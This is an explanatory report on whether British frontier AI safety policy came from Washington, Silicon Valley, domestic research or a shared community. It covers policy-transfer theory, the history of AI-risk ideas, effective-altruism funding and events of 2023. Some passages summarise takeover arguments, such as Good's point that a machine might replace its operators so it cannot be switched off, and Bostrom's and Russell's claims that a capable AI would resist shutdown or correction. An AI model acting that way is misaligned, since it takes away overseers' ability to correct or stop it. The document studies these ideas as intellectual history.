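# Anglo-American alignment in frontier AI safety policy

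## What the question is and what evidence could settle it

Since 2023 the British and American governments have described the dangers of the most capable AI systems in similar words, asked the same few companies for similar promises, and set up paired institutes to test those companies' models. Britain's position changed quickly. In March 2023 the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) listed existential risk (human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) as one example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central team should monitor, and called it "premature" to make specific rules for the large models behind chatbots. By November the same government, still led by Rishi Sunak, was hosting a world summit on what those models might do. Over the same summer and autumn, the White House gathered safety promises from the leading companies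 and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In November both countries announced testing institutes.

The question is where the new British view came from. Political scientists call the choice of which problem a policy addresses its framing, and framing affects which remedies seem relevant. If the problem is a bank's biased lending software, the obvious remedy is a right to challenge the bank's decision and a regulator to enforce that right, which is roughly the European Union's approach. Rules for banks do very little about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A government worried about that will want to examine the model itself, preferably before anyone can use it.

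### Frontier models and the offices that deal with them

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. Britain used this definition for the summit. It sets no fixed threshold, so a model stops qualifying as better ones arrive, and "exceed" includes models that nobody has built yet. The definition excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

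In 2023, frontier AI mostly meant large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents, then use smaller, carefully chosen datasets to train them to behave as the developers want. Officials put the cost of developing a top model at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, before long. Few organisations can pay that. Among those that do, known as frontier labs, the officials named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. DeepMind was founded in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014, so its influence is hard to assign to one country.

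A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially in dangerous areas. Testers might give it virology problems, or have it attack a deliberately weak computer network and count how often it breaks in. They can then use the scores to compare models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, found that two openly downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as the UK government acknowledged in 2023, users often find abilities that testing before release missed, and a better prompt or a web browser can bring out more.

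Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before release, also requires the company to hand the model over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to compel this and depends on the labs' goodwill. Britain therefore needs permission from mostly American companies to study their models.

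That institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025 and has over a hundred technical staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for policy for about three years. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) described technology policy as scattered across government in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Much of the activity on AI has since come from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It led a set of measures announced jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences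 against growing AI risks*, 2026), alongside wider work under a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table.

The White House sets the direction of US policy, often by executive order, which a later president can revoke unilaterally. The testing institute ranks lower, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

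### Four explanations

Perhaps the American government decided that frontier models were the problem, and Britain simply adopted that decision along with some of the means of carrying it out. The two states share intelligence and a military alliance, their officials talk constantly, and most of the companies in question are subject to American law. A British minister who wanted meaningful promises from those companies had good reason to ask for the same ones as the White House.

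Both governments may instead have taken the idea from Silicon Valley. In 2023 the heads of the AI labs were warning about their own products and proposing testing, voluntary commitments and special treatment for the largest models as remedies. A government short of specialists might well rely on the labs' account of the danger. Critics tend to view this influence with suspicion, since talk of future catastrophe may suit a company that would rather not discuss present harms. But officials could also have borrowed from the labs' engineers because the engineers knew more, without bad faith on either side.

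One argument that Britain's interest in AI safety developed at home is that Oxford and Cambridge had research centres on existential risk years before ChatGPT. When the white paper came out, Cambridge researchers immediately noticed its sentence on existential risk. In a published response, the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called the planned risk function encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it. Britain might also have chosen to focus on safety for domestic political reasons, without foreign prompting. Ministers had written in the white paper that leaving the European Union freed the country to find its own approach to AI, and safety could have given it a distinctive role.

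The last possibility is that officials in both capitals listened to the same circle of people and so reached similar policies without either government copying the other. People who had studied in Oxford worked in San Francisco, donors in California paid for research in England, and lab employees became civil servants. The best-known strand of this community is effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good for a given amount of effort and gives AI risk high priority. It began largely in Oxford, and much of its money came from California.

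These explanations can all be true. A philosopher in Oxford could have developed an argument with money from a Californian foundation, a lab could have written it into company policy, and the White House could have repeated it. Sunak could have heard it from any of them. The phrase "frontier AI", the testing institute, and the use of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a trigger for rules might also each have a different history.

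### Borrowing between governments

Political scientists have studied this kind of alignment for decades as "policy transfer", a term David Dolowitz and David Marsh coined in a 1996 article. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, use it for cases where policymakers in one place or time draw on what they know of policies, institutions, administrative arrangements and ideas from another. Benson and Jordan (2011), in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research*, explain that critics of an earlier term, "lesson drawing", thought it assumed that officials search freely and rationally for good ideas. Dolowitz and Marsh wanted a term that also covered cases where one government is "pushing, or even forcing another".

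Pressure on a country to adopt another's policy can be direct or indirect. Direct coercion is the forced transfer of a policy. Indirect coercion comes from spillovers and interdependence, when two countries are so entangled that the weaker one would lose too much by going its own way. The indirect kind deserves more attention for AI, because Britain may align with American policy without being asked. American models reach British users almost as soon as they come out, and AISI needs the labs' permission to test them early. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office described the institute's newest evaluations as "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

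Dolowitz and Marsh also distinguished the kinds of things one government can take from another. It may adopt the other's goals, instruments, institutions or only its ideas, or it may learn what mistakes to avoid. The borrowing can be anything from a straight copy to loose inspiration, so Britain could have taken an American idea and built something quite unlike the American institution around it, or the other way round. Policies can also spread through groups other than governments. Benson and Jordan list think tanks, philanthropic foundations, expert communities and multinational companies among those that later researchers added. Policy transfer can therefore include the Silicon Valley and shared-community explanations as well as the Washington one. But Benson and Jordan remark that almost any passing-on of knowledge could now count as policy transfer, and such a broad concept can't show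 which explanation is right.

It works best where the trail is clear, as with the Child Support Agency, a British body for assessing and collecting maintenance from absent parents. The Thatcher government announced the agency in a white paper in late 1990, and it started work in 1993. Dolowitz (2001), in *The British Child Support Agency*, traces its key elements to the American Child Support Enforcement System. Britain borrowed them voluntarily. Dolowitz argues that ministers became interested in the American system because of parallel developments in the two countries, so even this textbook case of borrowing had partly domestic causes. He blames the transfer for part of the agency's trouble in practice, and two successive governments spent a good deal of parliamentary time trying to fix the agency.

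British ministers had an established American child support system to copy. In 2023, however, both governments were improvising AI safety policy within months of each other, and the labs were talking to both.

### Four tests

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect. A British measure that came before its American counterpart is evidence that Britain didn't copy that measure from Washington. But officials talk to each other for weeks before they publish, so the government that publishes first may have been influenced by the other. Governments also like to claim they were first. The UK government's response to comments on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* calls Britain's institute the first government-backed organisation of its kind anywhere. Even if it was, the idea may have come from elsewhere.

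Shared wording is better evidence of where an idea came from. The UK government wrote in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that its understanding of frontier AI built on existing definitions, so there are earlier texts to look for. Common phrases don't help, because everybody wants AI to be safe and responsible. An unusual term, an oddly specific number or a list of dangers in the same peculiar order is much stronger evidence, because two writers are unlikely to produce it independently. Scholars of old manuscripts look for shared mistakes for the same reason. But if the British and American governments both copied from a third text, it will look as though one copied from the other.

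Another kind of evidence is who advised ministers, who joined the institutes and who paid for the research. The AI Security Institute advertises senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, which fits nearly every explanation. Individual careers are also ambiguous. Jade Leung, whose promotion the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did her doctorate at Oxford and worked on governance at OpenAI before she entered British government. Her career could be evidence of domestic influence, of Silicon Valley's influence, or of a community that spans both, depending on where she formed her views, which a CV can't show. A place on an advisory panel doesn't prove agreement either. The reviewers of the summit discussion paper included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher worried about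 AI takeover, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such scenarios. Funding is a little easier to trace because a grant has a funder and a date, but it may also go to somebody who already held the view.

The remaining test is how Britain responded when American AI policy changed after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. While two governments agree, outsiders can't tell whether one is following the other, so this change is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. But Britain had also changed government, in July 2024, when Labour took office under Keir Starmer, so a British shift in 2025 might have had a British cause. A minister can also rename an institute whose staff go on running the same tests, so a change in language may not mean a change in work. And if Britain did bend to American pressure in 2025, that would show dependence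 in that year, but not that the ideas of 2023 had come from Washington.

| Explanation | Who acted first | Whose wording | People and money | When Washington changed its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import from Washington | American measures, then British ones | British texts repeat earlier White House phrases | Advice comes mainly through American officials | Britain soon changes too |
| Import from Silicon Valley | The labs, then both governments | Company terms turn up in both governments' texts | Advisers and recruits come from the labs, or on the labs' money | Britain moves when the labs move |
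| Development at home | British papers and bodies, then American ones | Phrases come from older British research or official papers | British universities, civil servants and public funds | Britain holds its course |
| Shared community | Near-simultaneous moves with no steady leader | Both governments draw on papers with authors from both countries | The same people and funders appear on both sides | Experts keep cooperating while ministers' language drifts apart |

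Silicon Valley's influence is hardest to separate from that of the shared community, because many of the same people belonged to both in 2023. When a lab and an outside researcher agreed, we can't tell from their agreement which of them a minister was listening to. Disagreements are more useful evidence. In the dispute over whether testing should be voluntary or legally required, for example, a company's commercial interest and a safety researcher's advice can conflict, and the government has to choose between them.

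## British and American roots of concern about catastrophic AI risk, to 2022

The fear that machines might take over is much older than today's AI companies, and several of the first people to express it were English. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by lukeprog, begins in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler called for war on the machines before they could rule the earth. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". An American precursor came in 1949, when John von Neumann told an audience at the University of Illinois that machines complex enough to build other machines might build ever more capable ones, and that the process could become "explosive".

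### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good turned the old fear into an argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
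3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

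That proviso contains most of the modern worry about AI takeover. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers usually leave it out when they quote the sentence, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* leaves it out too. Good himself was hopeful in 1965, and opened by writing that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

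An ultraintelligent machine could, almost by definition, improve on human designs. Good gave less support for the claim that anybody would manage to build one. He granted that a machine of merely human intelligence would be a poor investment, since people are cheaper to make, but he guessed that spending twice as much might produce an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before 2000.

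Good didn't show that the improvement would be explosive either. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine's total gain will never reach twenty points, however many times it redesigns itself. If each redesign adds more than the last, there is no such ceiling. The outcome depends on whether the added intelligence helps more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems hinders. Decades later, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and still classed the returns from self-improvement as an open problem.

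This British argument also had American roots. According to Barrat, Good said that work on artificial neural networks had prompted him to write the paper, and IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early American learning machine. In 1967 he left Oxford for Virginia Tech, and he returned to Britain only once. In 1970 he made two arguments that AI safety researchers still use. He wrote that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He also argued that even a small chance of such a machine deserved attention because the consequences would be so large. He wanted somebody to start an association to study the matter.

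By 1998 Good had lost his optimism. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that "survival" in his famous first sentence should probably read "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Oxford, Cambridge and the Americans they talked to

In 2005 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, something like Good's association. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest account, although Sandberg worked there for most of its life and admits he is biased. The first money came from James Martin, an English writer on computing who had endowed a school at Oxford for research on the coming century. AI was not the main subject at first. The institute's first big project, with European Union funding, dealt with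 the ethics of enhancing human abilities. For some years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers.

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and he published it separately in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. The book built on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion by explaining why the resulting machine might be dangerous. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Critics replied that this assumes a machine that pursues one fixed goal without limit, and that real systems may be nothing like that. The book nevertheless became the standard statement of the case for concern in Britain and California.

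Bostrom had been discussing these ideas with Americans for years. In the 1990s he and Yudkowsky both took part in the extropians mailing list, an American forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. According to lukeprog, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later published first came up there. Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It later moved to California and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky had at first wanted to bring about superintelligence quickly, but then concluded that it would probably be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The Singularity Institute attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, since an AI might divert scarce resources that people need to survive.

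The American institute was five years older than the Oxford one, and the two soon shared a circle of contributors. In 2006 FHI helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote at length. LessWrong, the main online forum for people worried about AI, grew out of that blog. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. When the same argument appeared in an Oxford book and a Californian blog in 2010, it is therefore hard to tell where it originated.

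CSER, the Cambridge centre, has a better claim to separate British origins. One of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, gave civilisation only even odds of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. He worried at least as much about biotechnology as about AI. The other founders were Huw Price, an Australian philosopher at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had grown rich from Skype. They announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study*, a 2013 post for effective altruists. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI.

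The argument reached its largest British audience in December 2021, when Stuart Russell delivered the BBC's annual Reith Lectures. Russell grew up in England, studied at Oxford and has taught at Berkeley since the 1980s. He argued that engineers should not give machines fixed objectives, because a sufficiently capable machine will pursue even a slightly wrong objective and resist correction. He proposed machines that remain unsure what people want, and so have a reason to ask permission and to let people switch them off.

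### Three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Suleyman are Londoners. Legg, a New Zealander, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In January 2011, Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference devoted to AI, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. But much of DeepMind's capital came from California. Peter Thiel, who had also been a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, was among the first investors, and Elon Musk and Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

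Musk and Sam Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and recommended it publicly by early 2015. That December they and several researchers launched OpenAI in San Francisco as a non-profit, partly because they didn't want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build general AI alone. Two English influences, an Oxford book and a London company, thus helped bring about the American lab that later released ChatGPT. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, which they presented as a company for safety research. Tallinn, the co-founder of the Cambridge centre, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million.

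These connections complicate the view that Britain took its framing of AI risk from Silicon Valley. Some of the ideas that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic presented to the prime minister at Downing Street in 2023 came from Oxford.

### Effective altruism and its money

Much of the funding came through effective altruism. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In America, GiveWell had started looking two years earlier for the charities that did the most good per dollar. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, became Open Philanthropy. That organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and, according to Longterm Wiki, has directed over $4 billion in grants since 2014.

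Effective altruists moved from funding malaria nets to working on AI because of an expected-value calculation. Among eight billion people, a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves eight thousand lives on average. Counting the future generations that would otherwise never exist gives a far larger number, and few other causes can compete with it. I. J. Good had reasoned in much the same way in 1970. The argument's weak point is the probability, because nobody can measure it or show that a given research grant changes it. People also disagree about whether failing to create future generations wrongs anybody.

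Ord, by then a researcher at FHI, set out the case for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that doesn't share human aims at one in ten. These estimates are one philosopher's considered judgments and can't be checked against any record of such catastrophes, but they gave officials numbers they could repeat.

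Grants show how much of this British research depended on foreign donors. The Oxford figures up to 2016 come from Sandberg. The later ones are sums of entries in Open Philanthropy's database, so they are commitments, not spending. For Cambridge, EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* lists a donation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. *University of Cambridge*, by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that Tallinn co-founded, describes a larger gift. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021.

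| Recipient | Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | James Martin's school at Oxford | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
| FHI, Oxford | Amlin, an insurer | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| FHI, Oxford | Private donors | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| FHI, Oxford | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| FHI, Oxford | European Research Council | €2 million | After *Superintelligence* |
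| FHI, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | $20.4 million | From 2016 |
| CSER, Cambridge | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $200,000 | By June 2022 |
| CSER, Cambridge | Future of Life Institute | $1 million | About 2023 |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | At least $15.8 million | 2020 to June 2025 |

The GovAI total adds the $13.0 million in Open Philanthropy's list to the $2.8 million in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). Only about $3 million of it came before the end of 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* records that the first $450,000 went through a Californian charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

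Not all the Oxford money was for AI. Open Philanthropy lists only its 2017 grant of about $2 million under AI risk. It says its largest award, made in 2018, also covered biosecurity, a training programme and research on humanity's long-term prospects. It revised the amount of that award five times. Sandberg says much of the money went unspent because the philosophy faculty restricted hiring. The faculty froze the institute's recruitment and fundraising from 2020, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the institute's farewell statement on "increasing administrative headwinds". A British charity, the Leverhulme Trust, also gave £10 million for a centre on the future of intelligence, which opened in 2016 and was led from Cambridge with Oxford as a partner.

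The funding totals are good evidence for the view that Britain imported its framing from Silicon Valley. Open Philanthropy's grants of 2017 and 2018 came to £14.9 million by Sandberg's figures, more than three times what the Martin school, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first eleven years. A donor can have this kind of influence without dictating conclusions, by funding people who already agree with it while those who disagree find other work. In autumn 2023, critics made the stronger charge that such funders had captured British policy.

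British concern about catastrophic AI risk predates Open Philanthropy's funding. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Rees had written his book and co-founded the Cambridge centre, and *Superintelligence* was a bestseller before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Oxford in 2016. The donors had also learned some of their beliefs from Oxford philosophers. Californians were then funding people whose arguments had helped persuade them to give, as one would expect of a single community with members in both countries. American money did pay for the field's growth in Britain. FHI's governance programme, which began in 2017 with help from Open Philanthropy, became the institute's largest team, and its staff learned to write for ministers. Neither the original idea nor this expansion came from the US government.

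Several people followed the same route as the money. Nick Beckstead, an American philosopher, was a researcher at FHI when he and Ord wrote a chapter on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of Britain's chief scientific adviser. He then joined Open Philanthropy, where he worked on grants for such research. Allan Dafoe moved from Yale to Oxford in 2017 to set up the governance programme, and left for DeepMind in 2021. His early team included Jade Leung, who later worked at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. Jan Leike, a German researcher, went from FHI to DeepMind, then to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, the lukeprog of the timeline, ran Yudkowsky's institute before he too went to Open Philanthropy.

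### What the two governments had already said

Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 that AI might bring "pink-eyed terminators", but British policy first addressed the subject seriously in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). The strategy has long chapters on skills, investment and regulation, followed near the end by a short passage on AI that can do most of what people can and does not share their aims. In it, ministers promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", along with the upheaval, hard to predict, that such a system could bring to Britain and other countries.

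An earlier passage adds that worry about such systems "is by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Officials supported this by citing Russell's *Human Compatible* and *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article that Dafoe and Russell wrote for *MIT Technology Review* while Dafoe was still at Yale. They cited a paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, for the promise to steer AI in a "human-aligned direction". British officials' first serious statement on the subject therefore drew partly on a domestic source and partly on work by Russell, an Englishman in California, and Dafoe, an American academic who later moved to Oxford. They cited no American government document there.

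The strategy required little of anyone. It gave priority to the economic and social effects of existing AI. Its tasks for the next six to twelve months included having the Office for AI, a small policy unit, coordinate work on long-term risks. It scheduled work with defence officials and researchers on catastrophic risks for the final period, a year ahead and beyond. It did call for central government and the security services to treat more general AI as "a top-level security issue". AI entered the public National Risk Register only in 2023.

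Johnson quoted Ord's *The Precipice* at the United Nations on 22 September 2021, the day the strategy came out. He was speaking about climate change, so the quotation is better evidence that people in Downing Street were reading Ord than of any policy on AI. By then, FHI staff had spoken to Parliament, and Ord, Leung and others had published *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks.

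American officials had considered the question five years before the British strategy. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, on the grounds that the same steps would be right whether or not the fears were justified. Yet the national research plan published alongside it had a section on long-term safety and "value alignment". It discussed software that repeatedly improves itself, the loop Good had described, and asked for research on how to confine such systems and keep their goals intact.

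Under Donald Trump and in Joe Biden's first two years, the main American documents on AI focused on subjects other than catastrophic risk. Trump's 2019 executive order dealt with American leadership, research and standards. The National Security Commission on AI, which reported to Congress and the president in March 2021, advised watching progress towards more general AI, but most of its report concerned competition with China. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published by Biden's science office in October 2022, set out five principles covering safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. Officials wrote them with hiring, lending and policing in mind. The closest American match to the British passage came in December 2022, when Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks, including those from emerging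 technologies in general.

Britain therefore wasn't the first government to have the idea, but in 2021 it was more willing than the White House to call the danger serious in a statement of national policy. That makes it hard to argue that Britain's concern came from Washington. It could have spread through a declaration on cooperation in AI research that the two governments signed in September 2020. In its strategy, Britain promised to carry out the declaration and named energy as one field for joint work, but the passages on artificial general intelligence don't mention the declaration.

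## Britain's change of position, March to June 2023

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the white paper on AI to Parliament. The UK government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would each apply five principles in their own field: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider these principles at a later date, unless the voluntary version worked well enough. The scheme covered uses of AI, not the models themselves. Officials pointed out that a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article and when it gives medical advice.

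The harms that officials chose as illustrations indicate their priorities: fake pornographic videos, an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, biased credit scoring, household devices that record private life, disinformation and automated cyberattacks. The list did not include loss of control. Officials mentioned existential risk in a line much later in the paper, alongside the biosecurity risks of AI, and added that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

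In one passage that was closer to later policy, officials suggested tracking large language models by their training compute, which is much easier to measure and govern than data or talent. They thought the law might require companies to report models above a certain size, and they asked the public for views on using compute as a measure. A British department was therefore already considering training compute as a trigger for rules five weeks before the White House called in the heads of the AI companies. The same officials knew that developers were working on "alignment theory", but they ranked the problem low.

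### The pause letter and the advisers in Downing Street

In the same week, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, signed on the day the white paper was published, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The institute is the American charity that had given money to the Oxford and Cambridge centres.

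Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI law through its parliament, thought the letter had changed British policy. He told ITPro Today (*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, 2023) that Rishi Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only afterwards, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". The public record is consistent with his account, but he was defending a rival approach and watching from Brussels.

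The warnings inside the prime minister's office seem to have started earlier. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked on the Vote Leave campaign and with Sam Altman of OpenAI in Silicon Valley, came to Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned the White House that they could not fully explain how their own models behaved or say how dangerous they might be. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

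In this account, the British government wanted to hear the warning because the White House had already heard it. This gives some support to the view that Britain follows America, but the White House contributed only the example it set by listening. The warning came from two San Francisco companies, and a British adviser with a background in California brought it to London.

Dunn was writing three years later, relied mostly on anonymous sources, and is openly hostile to the companies' influence in Westminster. Some of the sources' memories are also doubtful. One said that the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, had published nothing in 2023, although it helped produce the white paper. If Dunn's dates are right, however, the labs' warning reached Downing Street before the white paper came out. In that case, contact with the companies was not enough to change policy, because the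 white paper still treated existential risk as remote.

A possible reason is that the prime minister's advisers and the technology department were listening to different people. One of Dunn's sources said that senior officials in the department "outsourced technical understanding to universities and institutions", and another complained that the advisory bodies were full of professors and lacked people from technology companies. Downing Street had been recruiting technologists since 2020, when Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, advertised for "weirdos and misfits". The neuroscientist James Phillips, one of the first to join, told Dunn that he had expected deep competence in government but found that technical expertise was often completely absent. In 2021, when he warned a group of MPs that a model could reflect someone else's politics, one of them asked him what AI was.

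The advisers didn't all have the same reasons for concern. Phillips warned the MPs about political influence. Dunn describes de Zoete as thrilled by the technology's potential and worried by its power. These concerns differed from the Oxford philosophers' argument about human extinction, though either could make a prime minister more willing to listen to it.

### An essay, a taskforce and a resignation

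Two weeks after the white paper, Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI start-ups in Europe and America and co-wrote an annual report on the field, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI companies should slow down. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his description of "God-like AI" as "a force beyond our control or understanding", which might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He wanted more research on alignment, cooperation between the labs and some government oversight. A column reposted on Today in the Markets also proposes that legislators question the heads of the labs under oath about safety, and that an international agency modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, do the research on general AI so that private companies would not race each other to build it.

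On 24 April Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money mainly as a way to catch up. The money would give Britain "sovereign" capability, pay for computing infrastructure and buy AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan also called safety the greatest capability Britain could develop, but largely because people would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

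The government had already announced the Taskforce in March, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy, so neither the pause letter nor Hogarth's essay can have prompted it. Ministers modelled it on a British precedent, the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, in which a small expert team led by a venture capitalist had wide authority to act quickly. The new team would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's new agency for high-risk research, advised them on setting it up while they looked for a chair.

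A week later, on 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, who was born in London and has spent most of his career in Canada, did much of the early work on neural networks, so it was hard to accuse him of not understanding the technology. Dunn reports that soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Hinton had told Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence carried huge risks. Officials had been imagining chatbots that launch nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously, but he was more immediately worried about persuasion. He said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol with tweets, and that a superintelligence might get people to do far more.

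### Two meetings with the companies

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The officials included the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's advisers on science, domestic policy and the economy. President Biden joined the meeting briefly.

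In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. It did not mention extinction. The phrase "current and potential risks" could include it, but only readers who already had extinction in mind would be likely to see it there. The White House called for action consistent with two existing American documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and a voluntary guide to managing AI risk. Participants discussed openness about AI systems, the ability to evaluate them, and their security against attackers. The executives promised little beyond further talks. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, named similar dangers and linked them to her earlier work in California protecting older people from online fraud.

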